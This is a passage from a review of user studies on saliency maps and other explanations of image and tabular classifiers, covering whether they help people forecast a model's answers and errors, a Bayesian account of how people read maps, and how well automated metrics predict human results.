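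People also seem to project their own choices onto newer AI systems. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices of generative AI, and 300 people in a separate experiment predicted the choices of other people. Participants projected their own choices onto the AI about as much as onto other people, but they predicted other people's choices much more accurately.

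### What maps and examples each contributed

Yang, Vong and colleagues also compared all the conditions with maps to all those without. After adjusting for familiarity and for the classifier's usual accuracy on the label, they found that maps made people better at predicting the classifier's mistakes but worse at predicting its correct answers.

Maps lowered the odds that people would forecast the true label by about 35% on photos the classifier got wrong and by about 43% on photos it got right. People with maps therefore doubted the classifier more, but not especially when it was wrong. Their forecast accuracy still rose by more percentage points on the classifier's mistakes than it fell on its correct answers, partly because accuracy on correct answers started so high.

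Maps also weakened the link between familiarity and people's predictions. For a photo of a barn that the classifier had called "flagpole", the map highlighted the weathervane more than the building. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole, so they could notice that focusing on the weathervane was a strange way to recognize a barn.

Example photos worked differently. The researchers used a computer to search for four "helpful" photos that would lead a second classifier to give the same answer as the first. Compared with random examples, these examples helped people predict the first classifier's correct answers but did not significantly change how well they predicted its mistakes. Examples were most useful when the labels were unfamiliar. Someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier can compare the photo with pictures of both.

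The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the helpful examples, because some of the random ones pointed to the wrong answer. Across all conditions, having examples was no better than having none.

### Photos that fool classifiers but not people

Belief projection should mislead people most when they find a photo easy to recognize and the model doesn't. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, tested this with natural adversarial images, unaltered photos that people recognize easily but classifiers confidently mislabel. For example, the classifier called an accordion a "vacuum" in an ordinary photo and a "breastplate" in an adversarial one.

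The researchers assigned 160 people to four groups of 40. Everyone saw 89 photos, split about evenly among the AI's adversarial errors, ordinary errors and correct answers. As before, people chose between the true label and a rival. The table converts the regression results into accuracy for a typical participant and label.

| Explanation | Adversarial errors | Ordinary errors | Correct answers |
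|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 27.5% | 97.3% |
| Maps | 48.8% | 43.8% | 94.7% |
| Examples | 35.4% | 32.1% | 88.4% |
| Maps and examples | 47.0% | 38.9% | 87.9% |

Maps helped people forecast both kinds of error, and helped significantly more with adversarial ones. Folke and colleagues think this is because the classifier tends to use strange features in adversarial photos, and maps show those features. But even with maps, people forecast fewer than half of the errors.

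Adding examples to the maps made forecasts worse. People who saw both scored 7 points lower on correct answers and 5 points lower on ordinary errors than people who saw only maps, and about the same on adversarial errors.

On these figures, maps add about 16 points of accuracy on ordinary errors and subtract 2.6 on correct answers. If those effects stayed the same, maps would improve overall accuracy as long as the classifier was right less than about 86% of the time. For the combined explanation tested by Yang, Vong and colleagues, the break-even point is about 64%.

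### An equation for reading a map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned belief projection into an equation. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the photo, $e$ is the saliency map and $c$ is a label. The prior, $P(c \mid x)$, is how strongly a person expects the model to answer $c$ before seeing the map. If people project their beliefs, the prior mostly reflects what they think the photo shows. The likelihood, $p(e \mid c, x)$, is how probable the map would seem to them if the model answered $c$. The denominator sums the product of prior and likelihood over all candidate labels, so that the beliefs sum to 1.

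To judge the likelihood, people are supposed to compare the map with the one they would draw themselves to justify the label:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \text{sim}(e, e^P_c))\big]$$

The person's own map for label $c$ is $e^P_c$. The similarity is 0 if the two maps share no highlighted area and 1 if they have the same pattern of highlights. The number $\lambda$ sets how sharply the likelihood falls as the maps become less similar.

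The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's universal law of generalization, under which people's tendency to extend what they know about one thing to another falls exponentially with the psychological distance between the two. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) supports the law with 605,019 human judgments of natural images.

With only two possible labels, the map matters only through the ratio of the two likelihoods:

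$$\frac{p(e \mid \text{rival}, x)}{p(e \mid \text{own}, x)} = \exp\big[\lambda\,(\text{sim}_{\text{rival}} - \text{sim}_{\text{own}})\big]$$

In an invented case, a person looks at a photo of a barn and is 90% sure that the model will answer "barn" and not "flagpole". The map highlights the weathervane. Its similarity is 0.8 to the map the person would draw for "flagpole" and 0.3 to the one they would draw for "barn". If $\lambda$ is 5, the map is $e^{5 \times 0.5} \approx 12$ times likelier under "flagpole", and belief in that answer rises from 0.1 to

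$$\frac{0.1 \times 12}{0.1 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 1} = \frac{1.2}{2.1} \approx 0.57$$

If the model did answer "flagpole", the map has changed a wrong forecast into a right one.

With another photo, the model does answer "barn", but it gets there in an odd way. The map's similarity is 0.52 to the person's map for "flagpole" and 0.30 to their map for "barn", which makes it about 3 times likelier under "flagpole". The person's belief in the right answer falls from 0.9 to

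$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3} = \frac{0.9}{1.2} = 0.75$$

This person would probably still forecast "barn", but if many people reasoned this way, the share forecasting "barn" would drop. The map may describe the model faithfully, but it misleads the person because they expect a correct model to use the same evidence they would.

According to the equation, a map doesn't change someone's belief if they would highlight the same region to justify either label, because the two similarities are then equal and their ratio is 1. People would presumably highlight much the same parts of a fox for "kit fox" and "red fox", or the same vehicle for "dump truck" and "pickup".

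### How well the equation fits

To test the equation, Yang, Folke and Shafto measured each of its parts. They used 89 photos chosen the same way as those in the study by Folke and colleagues, and apparently the same set. The classifier had got 30 right and 59 wrong.

1. A group of 41 people forecast the classifier's answers without maps. Their average forecast for each photo supplied the prior.
2. Another 137 people drew around the parts of each photo that mattered for a given label. Of these, 65 did so for the true label and 72 for the rival. The averages of their drawings served as the maps people would expect.
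3. A separate group of 46 people forecast the classifier's answers with maps. The researchers compared these forecasts with the equation's results.

Without maps, people predicted 73% of the time that the classifier would choose the true label. Their predictions were correct for about 33% of the classifier's errors and 86% of its correct answers. With maps, their accuracy rose to 47% on the errors and fell to 83% on the correct answers. The equation produced almost the same pattern, though it contains no information about whether the classifier was right.

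Across the photos, the equation's predicted accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual accuracy. Much of that correlation could come from the prior, because people who see the same photo will make similar forecasts with or without a map. A forecast that ignored the map would therefore also do fairly well.

A fairer test is how much the map part of the equation adds. The researchers compared the full equation with the prior alone, each time leaving out one photo, fitting $\lambda$ to the others and predicting the one left out. Including the map reduced the average squared error by 0.014 (p = 0.006). They don't state the error of the prior alone in the text, but it follows from how much the maps changed people's accuracy, which was 8 points on average with a standard deviation of 17:

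$$0.08^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 0.035$$

The map part therefore removed about 40% of the squared error, reducing the typical error from about 19 percentage points to 15. Some of the remaining error must be due to chance, because each photo had fewer than 50 forecasts per group.

The equation also fit worse when the researchers compared maps pixel by pixel with a simpler distance measure (p = 0.02), or when they used a curve on which the likelihood didn't rise steadily with similarity (p = 0.003). They had registered these tests in advance, but later loosened the rule for excluding careless drawings because the original rule would have removed 82% of the people in one group. The results were similar under both rules.

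People's predictions were less accurate with a map than without one for 33 of the 89 photos. Yang, Folke and Shafto attribute this to poor maps, but under their equation a good map can also reduce accuracy if the classifier reaches the right answer in an unexpected way.

Using the equation to predict whether a new map will help takes about as much work as running the experiment, because researchers must first collect forecasts and drawings from many people.

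### Better discrimination or more doubt

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can show whether saliency maps make people better at telling a model's errors from its correct answers or only more suspicious. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to people deciding whether to take an AI's advice, distinguishing between their ability to tell good advice from bad and their general readiness to accept it.

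The usual measure of discrimination is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of the model's correct answers that people forecast to be right, and $F$ is the share of its errors that they forecast to be right. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If people only become more doubtful, $H$ and $F$ both fall and $d'$ stays the same. A $d'$ of 0 means they can't tell the two kinds of item apart.

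The table shows $H$, $F$ and $d'$ without and with explanations, calculated from each study's average results. It includes two earlier experiments, by Alqaraawi and colleagues on cats and horses and by Ray, Cogswell and colleagues on VQA. The figures for cats and horses depend on the interpretation of that study's results given earlier.

| Experiment and explanation | Forecast "right" when the model was right | Forecast "right" when it was wrong | $d'$ |
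|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Vong and colleagues, maps and examples | 85.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 56.0% | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Folke and colleagues, maps, ordinary errors | 97.3% → 94.7% | 72.5% → 56.2% | 1.33 → 1.46 |
| Folke and colleagues, maps, adversarial errors | 97.3% → 94.7% | 74.3% → 51.2% | 1.27 → 1.58 |
| Yang, Folke and Shafto, maps | 86% → 83% | 67% → 53% | 0.64 → 0.88 |
| Cats and horses, maps on study examples | 79.2% → 79.6% | 62.9% → 53.5% | 0.48 → 0.74 |
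| VQA, ordinary attention maps | 64.0% → 63.2% | 50.7% → 50.4% | 0.34 → 0.33 |
| VQA, human-like attention and error maps | 64.0% → 65.2% | 50.7% → 44.9% | 0.34 → 0.52 |

In the largest experiment, by Yang, Vong and colleagues, people's predictions changed almost entirely because they doubted the AI more. If they had only become doubtful enough to catch 44% of the AI's errors, their accuracy on its correct answers would have fallen from 85.3% to about 77%. It fell to 78.9%.

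In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, people with maps became better at telling the classifier's errors from its correct answers. By the same calculation, doubt alone would have cut their accuracy on the classifier's correct answers from 86% to about 76%, but they scored 83%.

One likely reason for the difference is that the 2022 photos included adversarial errors. In the study by Folke and colleagues, $d'$ rose by about 0.3 for adversarial errors and by only about 0.1 for ordinary ones. Maps seem to help people tell the model's errors from its correct answers when the errors come with stranger maps. Otherwise, a map may just remind people that the model can be wrong.

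These values are rough because a $d'$ calculated from averages can differ from the average of individual people's $d'$. The differences between the values also come without significance tests. If the results of Folke and colleagues are measured in log-odds instead of $d'$, the improvement for ordinary errors almost vanishes, but some improvement for adversarial errors remains.

Extra doubt can help people who trust a model too much, but there are easier ways to create it, such as telling them how often the model is wrong. None of the three Rutgers experiments included a group that was told only this. Doubt can also do harm when the AI is good. In *Beyond AI advice*, people working with an AI much more accurate than they were would have done better just by taking more of its advice.

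### Studies that fit and studies that don't

Müller lists four studies in which saliency maps were more helpful when the AI was wrong, but they provide less support than four independent studies would. Two of them, by Folke and colleagues and by Yang, Folke and Shafto, apparently share their photos. In the third, a VQA experiment by Alipour and colleagues, many participants saw other explanations besides maps. The fourth drew on interviews with AI developers and also found that maps can expose faults in a model that is giving correct answers.

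That last finding points to a limit of judging maps by how well people forecast with them. A map that highlights something odd when the model's answer is correct can make a person wrongly forecast an error on that photo, but it may also be the first sign that the model will fail on later photos.

The clearest exception is Shen and Huang's study, in which maps made people worse at guessing a classifier's wrong answers. Participants already knew that the model's answer was not the true label, so the maps could not help by correcting a mistaken belief that the model was right. That could explain why the maps didn't help, but not why they made people's guesses worse.

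Other failures fit the equation better. The ordinary attention maps in the VQA experiment by Ray, Cogswell and colleagues looked about as sensible when the model was wrong as when it was right, so they gave people no reason to think the model had seen something different. The same may be true of the fox experiments.

In a related study of object detection, in which a model both finds and names objects in a picture, Hsiao and coauthors found that seeing the model's outputs improved people's understanding of it, and that adding saliency maps didn't improve it further. People already attended to the features that mattered to the model, so the maps gave them little new information.

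The right-versus-wrong pattern reverses when people classify the image themselves with an AI's help. In such tasks, according to Müller, maps helped only when the AI was right. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) found something similar when people answered questions about written passages. Helpful explanations could lower their performance by supporting wrong AI predictions. An explanation that makes an answer look reasonable helps people predict what the AI will say but makes it harder for them to notice when the AI is wrong.

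### Different people use explanations differently

The 2022 equation describes how an average person reads a map, but participants may not all follow the same procedure. In the experiment by Yang, Vong and colleagues, scores varied more among people who saw explanations than among people who didn't, so the explanations evidently affected some people much more than others.

Two recent studies examined these differences using tables of data instead of images. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's output, then built computer models of the reasoning strategies they heard. They fitted these models to the predictions of 335 other people. Each case had five attributes, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity, and the AI gave it one of two labels.

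Some participants saw signed scores, with bars showing how strongly each attribute pushed the AI towards either label. Others saw a version that replaced negative scores with zero, as Grad-CAM does. A third group saw no scores.

When participants saw signed scores, the fitted models matched them to a single strategy of adding up the bars for each label and choosing the larger total. When the negative scores were missing, participants split into several groups. These results cover three datasets and leave out the 14% of participants whose answers looked random.

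| Strategy when negative scores were missing | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Work out which label each important attribute favors, then add up the evidence | 37–39% |
| Ignore the scores and rely on a few attributes that seem to matter in general | 22–35% |
| Recall earlier cases with similar values on the attributes marked as important | 18–37% |
| Look for patterns in the scores and ignore the attributes' values | 3–7% |

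People who added up the evidence made the most accurate forecasts, and those who ignored the scores generally made the least accurate. The researchers suggest that saliency maps that leave out negative evidence may be harder to interpret for the same reason, but their study didn't test this with images. Signed scores also have an unfair advantage when people can see them during the test, because adding them up comes close to calculating the AI's answer. However, people who had trained with either kind of score still did better than the third group after the scores were removed, so they had learned something about the AI.

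The strategies are inferred from as few as 18 forecasts per session. On average, the fitted models gave a probability of about 73% to the choice a person made when people saw signed scores, 68% when they saw unsigned scores and 63% when they saw none. The fitted models predicted people's choices better than standard machine learning models did. However, on a measure that penalizes extra parameters, a small neural network did better for people who saw signed scores.

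A companion study, *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), compared explanations that give each attribute a fixed weight with decision-tree explanations. The 340 participants predicted an AI's labels for wines and mushrooms, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data and explanation | Accuracy with it visible | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, decision tree | 74.8% | 63.9% |
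| Wine, weights | No significant difference from memory | 72.3% |
| Mushrooms, decision tree | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms, weights | 65.6% | No significant difference from visible |

Decision trees worked well while people could see them, but people had trouble remembering them. Weights were easier to remember but less helpful for the mushrooms, where the attributes don't simply add up. If the same holds for saliency maps, a map that helps while it is visible could seem useless in an experiment that removes it before the test. The best kind of explanation would also depend on the model's behavior.

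The researchers' computer model of a participant chooses the strategy with the highest value of

$$V = \text{expected accuracy} - \gamma \times \text{expected time}$$

where $\gamma$ is how much the person minds spending time. When both kinds of explanation were available for the wines, the simulated participants preferred to follow the decision tree, which took about 9 seconds, over estimating from the weights, which took about 11 seconds and was slightly more accurate. A real person who has six seconds to spend on a photo may likewise ignore a map that would have helped.

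Both studies also excluded people who failed questions about how to read the explanations. The first excluded 165 and the second excluded 300, nearly as many as remained. Without such screening, even more participants might misread an explanation or ignore it.

To apply these models to saliency maps, researchers would have to add a step before the reasoning, in which the person decides what the highlighted patch is. Tables don't need this step because their attributes are already labeled, but two people may see different things in the same patch of a map.

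## Studies that vary the saliency method or the correctness of the map

The choice of saliency method can't explain most of the conflict between studies, because the same method has produced very different results. Grad-CAM maps made no measurable difference to people's forecasts about a VQA model. They raised people's accuracy by about 21 points when a classifier relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves, but didn't help when a classifier confused two kinds of fox.

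Studies that compare popular saliency methods on the same task usually find that participants' scores differ by a few points. One experiment varied how faithful the maps were and found a larger effect, but even with perfectly faithful maps, more than half the participants scored below 80% on a two-choice task. None of the comparisons below includes a no-map baseline, so they can rank the maps but can't show that any of them helps.

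### Three methods on the same test

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM with two methods that produce very different pictures. Guided Backpropagation passes only positive signals back from the classifier's score to the pixels, and the result looks like a drawing of the object's edges. LIME, a perturbation method, highlights whole segments of the photo.

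The researchers recruited graduates in information and communication technology because they may one day have to assess AI models. The final sample was 168 people, about half of whom had no experience with saliency maps. The analyses cover 166 people. Each person saw maps from only one method.

Each of the 12 trials covered one ImageNet class. Participants saw three photos of the class with their saliency maps. They then estimated what percentage of photos of that class the classifier gets right, and predicted whether it would be right on each of six more photos. At the end, they rated their trust in the maps and their satisfaction with them. In the table, an asterisk marks a result significantly worse than Grad-CAM's.

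| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error when estimating the classifier's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points* | 21.3 points* |
| Wrong forecasts about single photos | 37% | 39% | 40%* |
| Satisfaction with the maps (out of 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (out of 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |

Grad-CAM did best on both tests of ability, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that Guided Backpropagation would. Ratings of trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups, so they didn't indicate which maps people could use best.

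The differences in ability were small. The gap of 3 percentage points between Grad-CAM and LIME amounts to about two of the 72 forecasts each person made. Grad-CAM may also have had an unfair advantage, because its maps lay over a clearly visible photo. LIME's maps showed the photo only faintly, and Guided Backpropagation's didn't show it at all. Everyone could see the original photo above the map, but people in the other two groups had to match up the two pictures in their heads.

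Kares and colleagues describe error rates of 37% to 40% as only slightly better than chance. The classifier was a standard ResNet-50, which labels about 76% of ImageNet's validation photos correctly. If the test photos were typical, someone who always predicted that the classifier would be right would have been wrong only about 24% of the time.

The instructions may be partly to blame. The researchers told participants that a classifier is probably working well if the map highlights the animal and may perform poorly if it highlights something else, and participants had to pass a quiz that included this rule. But in the VQA experiment with error maps, ordinary attention maps covered the relevant region about as well when the model was wrong as when it was right. If the same was true here, the researchers had taught participants to rely on a poor clue.

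### Older comparisons between maps

Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022), in *Responsibility*, found almost no difference between three kinds of map. They asked 300 crowd workers to predict which of five labels (bird, cat, dog, aircraft or car) a classifier had given a photo. Workers studied five photos with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for five new ones. The classifier was wrong on half of the photos, so someone who just named what they saw would score about 50%.

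Besides Grad-CAM and LIME, the study tested SHAP, which also scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The other three explanations each showed a photo from the training data:

- the photo that had most changed an important connection in the network during training (the researchers' own method, called Responsibility)
- a photo that a statistical technique called influence functions had picked out as important to the answer
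- the photo that looked most similar to the test photo, among those of the class the classifier had chosen

| Explanation | Average accuracy of groups that saw it |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.8% |
| LIME | 56.2% |
| SHAP | 55.4% |
| Responsibility | 62.6% |
| Influence functions | 50.2% |
| Most similar training photo | 64.8% |

This is weak evidence that the three kinds of map are equally useful, because every worker saw two explanations at once. There were 15 pairs of explanations, with 20 workers for each, and each explanation's figure in the table averages the five pairs that include it. The scores for Grad-CAM and LIME therefore both include the workers who saw those two together. Each score also includes workers who saw the map beside a training photo and may have ignored the map. Both features push the scores closer together and could easily hide a real difference between the methods.

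A training photo from the class that the classifier chose nearly reveals its answer. Yet the groups that saw the most similar photo averaged only 64.8%, so many workers didn't use the photo as a clue or were distracted by the other explanation. Workers who said they preferred that photo to their other explanation scored 81.5%, while those who preferred Grad-CAM scored 47.5%, slightly less than they would have scored by naming the object. Workers nonetheless preferred Grad-CAM more often than any other explanation.

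Larger gains have come from maps that add information Grad-CAM leaves out. For instance, the reconstructions by Giulivi and colleagues made people better at predicting a classifier's mistakes but worse at predicting its correct answers. The researchers had written that they would expect people given an uninformative explanation to predict well only when the model was right. The Grad-CAM group did just that, which suggests that its maps added little to the photo.

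*ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) adapted Grad-CAM to object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. Suppose a detector has found two people, and someone wants to know why it drew the left box. Because Grad-CAM gives each pattern a single weight for the whole photo, its map highlights a pattern that matters for the left person on the right person too.

ODAM (short for Object Detector Activation Maps) keeps a separate weight for every position:

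$$H^{(p)} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^{(p)} \circ A^k\Big)$$

Here $p$ is one detected object, $A^k$ is a feature map, and $w_k^{(p)}$ is a grid of the gradients at each position, slightly smoothed to reduce noise. The symbol $\circ$ means the method multiplies the two grids position by position. Positions around the other person have gradients near zero, so they stay mostly dark.

In the user study, people looked at a map and drew a box around the object they thought the detector had found. They did better with ODAM than with standard maps. This task suits saliency maps unusually well because the location of the highlight is the answer. If a map highlights everyone in a crowd, people can't tell from it which person the detector found. The result doesn't show that ODAM would help people predict whether the detector will make a mistake.

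### Setting faithfulness directly

When researchers compare real saliency methods, they can't tell which property of the maps caused a difference in the results. A Grad-CAM map and a LIME map of the same photo differ in faithfulness, but also in color, level of detail and how much of the photo they highlight. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the maps themselves and varying only their faithfulness.

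Their 200 participants forecast how a simulated AI would classify curves. The researchers made each curve from two parts:

1. They generated a random walk of 200 points, which wanders up and down without any meaning.
2. They added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B), which covered 30 points at a random place.

The random walk produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people couldn't easily tell which one determined the class. A map over the curve marked the deciding region but didn't show whether it contained a peak or a valley, so people still had to look at the curve and work out the rule.

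One group saw maps that marked exactly the right region. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlight randomly to the left or right so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the true feature. All the maps contained the same amount of noise and looked equally convincing. Participants made 20 forecasts with feedback, then 20 more without it, and could see the maps throughout. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

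| Overlap with the true feature | People | Average accuracy | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People whose maps had 70% or 55% overlap predicted significantly less accurately than people with perfect maps. Accuracy also fell significantly between 85% and 70% overlap. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain. Accuracy barely changed between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points.

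Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which maps are no longer useful and making them worse changes little. But a steady decline that stops when people are reduced to guessing would produce much the same numbers. Accuracy fell by similar amounts from 100% to 85% overlap (6.6 points) and from 85% to 70% (8.1 points). At 70%, it was only 4.4 points above guessing, so it had little room to fall further.

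A map with 70% overlap is nearly worthless, possibly because shifting the highlight changes the shape people see. If a peak is highest in the middle and the highlight has moved by 30% of its width, the top of the peak sits closer to the edge of the highlighted region than to its center. The region then mostly shows a slope, which may rise or fall depending on which way the highlight moved. Consistent with this, some participants said that the AI used trends.

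### Perfect maps that only some people could use

Few of the people who saw perfect maps scored near the group's average of 69.0%. Of the 51 people, 23 scored at least 80%, while many others scored close to chance. If the 23 averaged about 90%, the other 28 must have averaged about 52%. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less faithful maps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who did well, rather than lowering everyone's score a little.

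The experiment doesn't show why so many people failed with perfect maps, but some apparently paid attention only to the highlighting. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the map, saying, for example, that the AI focused on the hot areas. They understood that the map marked something important, but not that they should compare the curve's shape in the highlighted areas.

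Some participants predicted the AI well but did not correctly describe its rule. Of the 23 people who scored at least 80% with perfect maps, 12 correctly said that the AI used local peaks or valleys, nine described the wrong feature, and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to respond to the highlighted shape without being able to put it into words, since abstract curves are hard to describe. The researchers also had to judge brief written answers, so their scoring could explain some of the mismatch.

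The opposite also happened with 85% overlap, where 17 people stated the rule correctly but only eight of them scored at least 80%. A person who knows that peaks mean Class A can still predict wrongly if the map marks the wrong part of the curve. Alqaraawi and colleagues had similarly found, with cats and horses, that maps changed which features people named much more than they improved forecasts. Studies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same maps depending on whether they ask people to describe the model's behavior or forecast it.

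Participants' sense of understanding was an even poorer guide. With 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did little better than guessing. With perfect maps, 59% agreed. Ratings of the explanations correlated with forecasting accuracy only in the group with perfect maps, and only weakly to moderately (0.28 to 0.43).

### What invented curves can't show about photos

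Synthetic data let Baer and colleagues study faithfulness separately from other factors. With a real classifier, nobody knows for certain what drove an output, so researchers can only estimate how faithful its maps are, and different estimation methods can disagree. Baer and colleagues wrote the classification rule themselves, so they knew whether a map was faithful. Participants also couldn't rely on recognizing an object, as they can with a photo of a dog.

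That second advantage also makes the results harder to apply to photos. People who forecast an image classifier's output start with strong expectations, and much of a map's benefit seems to come from correcting them, but nobody has expectations about a random curve. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether faithful maps help people notice errors. With a real model, a map can accurately reflect the model and still highlight something irrelevant to the true label, as in the husky task. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately.

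The rule was also simple, and real maps may be wrong in ways other than a sideways shift, such as scattering their highlights or missing part of a feature. It also isn't clear where real methods would fall on a scale from 55% to 100%, because that depends on how researchers measure faithfulness. Without a no-map baseline, it's impossible to tell whether maps with 70% overlap misled people or had no effect on them.

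Still, the experiment shows that a large loss of faithfulness can make an otherwise helpful map useless. This could explain some null results with real models. It can't explain all of them, though, because Colin and colleagues found that their maps were no less faithful for foxes, where they didn't help, than for huskies, where they did.

### Whether automated metrics predict human forecasts

Developers of saliency methods usually judge them with automated metrics, which are cheap and need no participants. If these metrics predicted how well people forecast a model's accuracy or outputs, they could replace many user studies. To test this, Kares and colleagues calculated seven metrics for the maps their participants saw. Bold marks the best score on each metric, according to their interpretation.

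| Metric | What it measures | Better score | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Classifier's confidence as the most highlighted pixels return to a blurred photo | Higher | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | Classifier's confidence as the most highlighted pixels turn black | Lower | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | How closely confidence tracks the map's values as pixels return | Higher | 0.734 | **0.830** | 0.486 |
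| Sparseness | How concise the map is | Lower | **0.428** | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy | How widely the map spreads its highlights | Lower | 10.49 | **9.30** | 10.11 |
| Sensitivity | How much the map changes after a tiny change to the photo | Lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
| Localization | Share of the highlighting that falls inside a box around the object | Higher | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |

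Guided Backpropagation ranked first on four of the seven metrics, but people forecast best with Grad-CAM. Insertion, deletion and monotonicity are all supposed to measure faithfulness, but no single method ranks first on all three.

Sparseness and entropy are both supposed to measure how concise a map is, but they rank the three methods in opposite orders, so one of them may be reversed. If a higher sparseness score actually means a more concise map, Guided Backpropagation scores best on five of the seven metrics, which is even harder to reconcile with the human results.

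The researchers also checked whether people estimated the classifier's accuracy better for classes whose maps scored well. Of the 21 comparisons (seven metrics for each of three methods), 12 were statistically significant. In seven of those 12, better scores went with worse estimates. (Reversing the sparseness scale would change this to five of 12.) Deletion and localization were the only metrics whose significant results were all in the expected direction, and each had significant results for only two of the three methods.

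Even these results are shaky, because they rest on just 12 classes. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes, which could differ in ways unrelated to the maps. If everyone guesses that the classifier is right 80% of the time, they will be off by 5 points for a class where the true figure is 85% and by 30 points for a class where it is 50%. Any metric that happens to be better for the first class will then seem to predict accurate estimates.

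This could explain the result for localization. People who had learned that highlighting on the animal is a good sign would give high estimates when the map highlighted the object. If the classifier did well on most of those classes, their estimates would be close to the truth.

Other studies also give little reason to trust the metrics. Colin and colleagues found no clear link between faithfulness scores and how much maps improved people's predictions, and Müller concludes that automated metrics typically don't match the results of user studies. Khadivpour and colleagues tried a different substitute for people, a second neural network trained to predict whether a classifier would be right. Its predictions were 58.6% accurate without explanations. Adding the most similar training photo gave the lowest accuracy of any condition, 58.2%. Human workers did best with that kind of photo, though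 their task and images were different.

Baer and colleagues point out that comparisons between real methods may miss an effect of faithfulness, because the methods differ in other ways and their scores are often close together. They avoid both problems in their own experiment and find that faithfulness matters when the differences are large. A metric might therefore be useful for rejecting very bad maps, but there is no good evidence that a slightly better score on a metric means people will forecast better.

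### From forecasts to decisions

Forecasting experiments assume that being able to predict an AI is useful. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from such experiments predict how well explanations help people make decisions with an AI. Both the forecasting task and the decision task used the question of whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI answered it correctly 75% of the time.

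The two kinds of explanation were a set of four photos of plates that the AI treated as similar and a list of the ingredients it had recognized. Neither was a saliency map. In the forecasting task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, then forecast the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 other people answered the question themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

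| | Example photos | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Own decision, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

The forecasting task gave no evidence that either kind of explanation was better. In the decision task, people who saw example photos were significantly better at rejecting the AI's wrong advice. After forecasting, 62% of people preferred the AI with example photos, but after making decisions, 63% preferred the one with ingredient lists.

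Buçinca and colleagues attribute the mismatch to mental effort. People have to study an explanation to forecast an AI's answer from it. When they make their own decisions, they can skip the explanation and accept the advice, and they may be more likely to do so when the explanation is tiring to read. Participants did rate the ingredient lists as more demanding than the example photos. In a small follow-up, 11 people thought aloud while making decisions, which probably made them pay more attention. Eight preferred the example photos, as people had in the forecasting task.

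The evidence of a mismatch in performance is narrower than the title suggests. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in either task, and a gap appeared in the decision task only when the AI was wrong. Neither task shows that the explanations helped people much. Forecasters knew the true answer, so they could have scored 75% by assuming that the AI was always right, but they scored 64%. In the decision task, people got 46% right without the AI, 68% with its advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. They would have scored 75% by always following the advice.

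Forecasting results therefore can't substitute for results on decisions, and this probably applies to saliency maps too. Baer and colleagues accept the point but call forecasting a minimal requirement, because explanations that can't help people predict an AI under controlled conditions are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This argument seems reasonable when an explanation is supposed to work by helping people understand the AI. It is less convincing when a map could help just by drawing a doctor's attention to something they had overlooked, such as a faint fracture on an X-ray.

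Müller gives a stronger reason to study forecasting, which is that it can show whether maps help AI developers and people who evaluate the safety of vision systems. These people often have the correct labels already and need to find out when the model will get an image wrong.

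## What reviews that pool the studies can and cannot explain

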